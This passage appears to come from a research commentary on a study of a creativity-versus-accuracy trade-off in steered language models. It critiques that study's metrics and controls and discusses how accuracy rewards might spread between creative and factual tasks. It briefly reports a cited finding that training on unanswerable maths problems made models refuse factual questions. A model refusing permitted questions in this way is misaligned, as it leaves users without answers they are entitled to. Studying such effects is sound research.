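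Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into how current models represent text, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. One of their creativity scores measures how far apart in meaning consecutive sentences are, so it isn't surprising that pushing a model towards bigger jumps makes it worse at trivia. The control was also imperfect. A direction for positive and negative sentiment, which should have been unrelated to the creativity direction, had a similarity of −0.46 with it in one of the models. Most importantly, the researchers applied the same push to every prompt, while training can teach a model to behave differently in a story and in a quiz. They suggest separating the two modes, for example by routing creative and factual requests differently.

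The shared components could still cause problems for a reward that checks accuracy only on factual prompts. If embellishment can spread from poems to factual answers, caution could spread the other way, even if no poem is penalized for inaccuracy. Song, Shi and Zhao saw a similar spread in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, when training on unanswerable mathematics problems made models refuse factual questions. A developer could test for this by training one model with the accuracy term on factual prompts only and another without the term, then asking readers to compare the models' stories.
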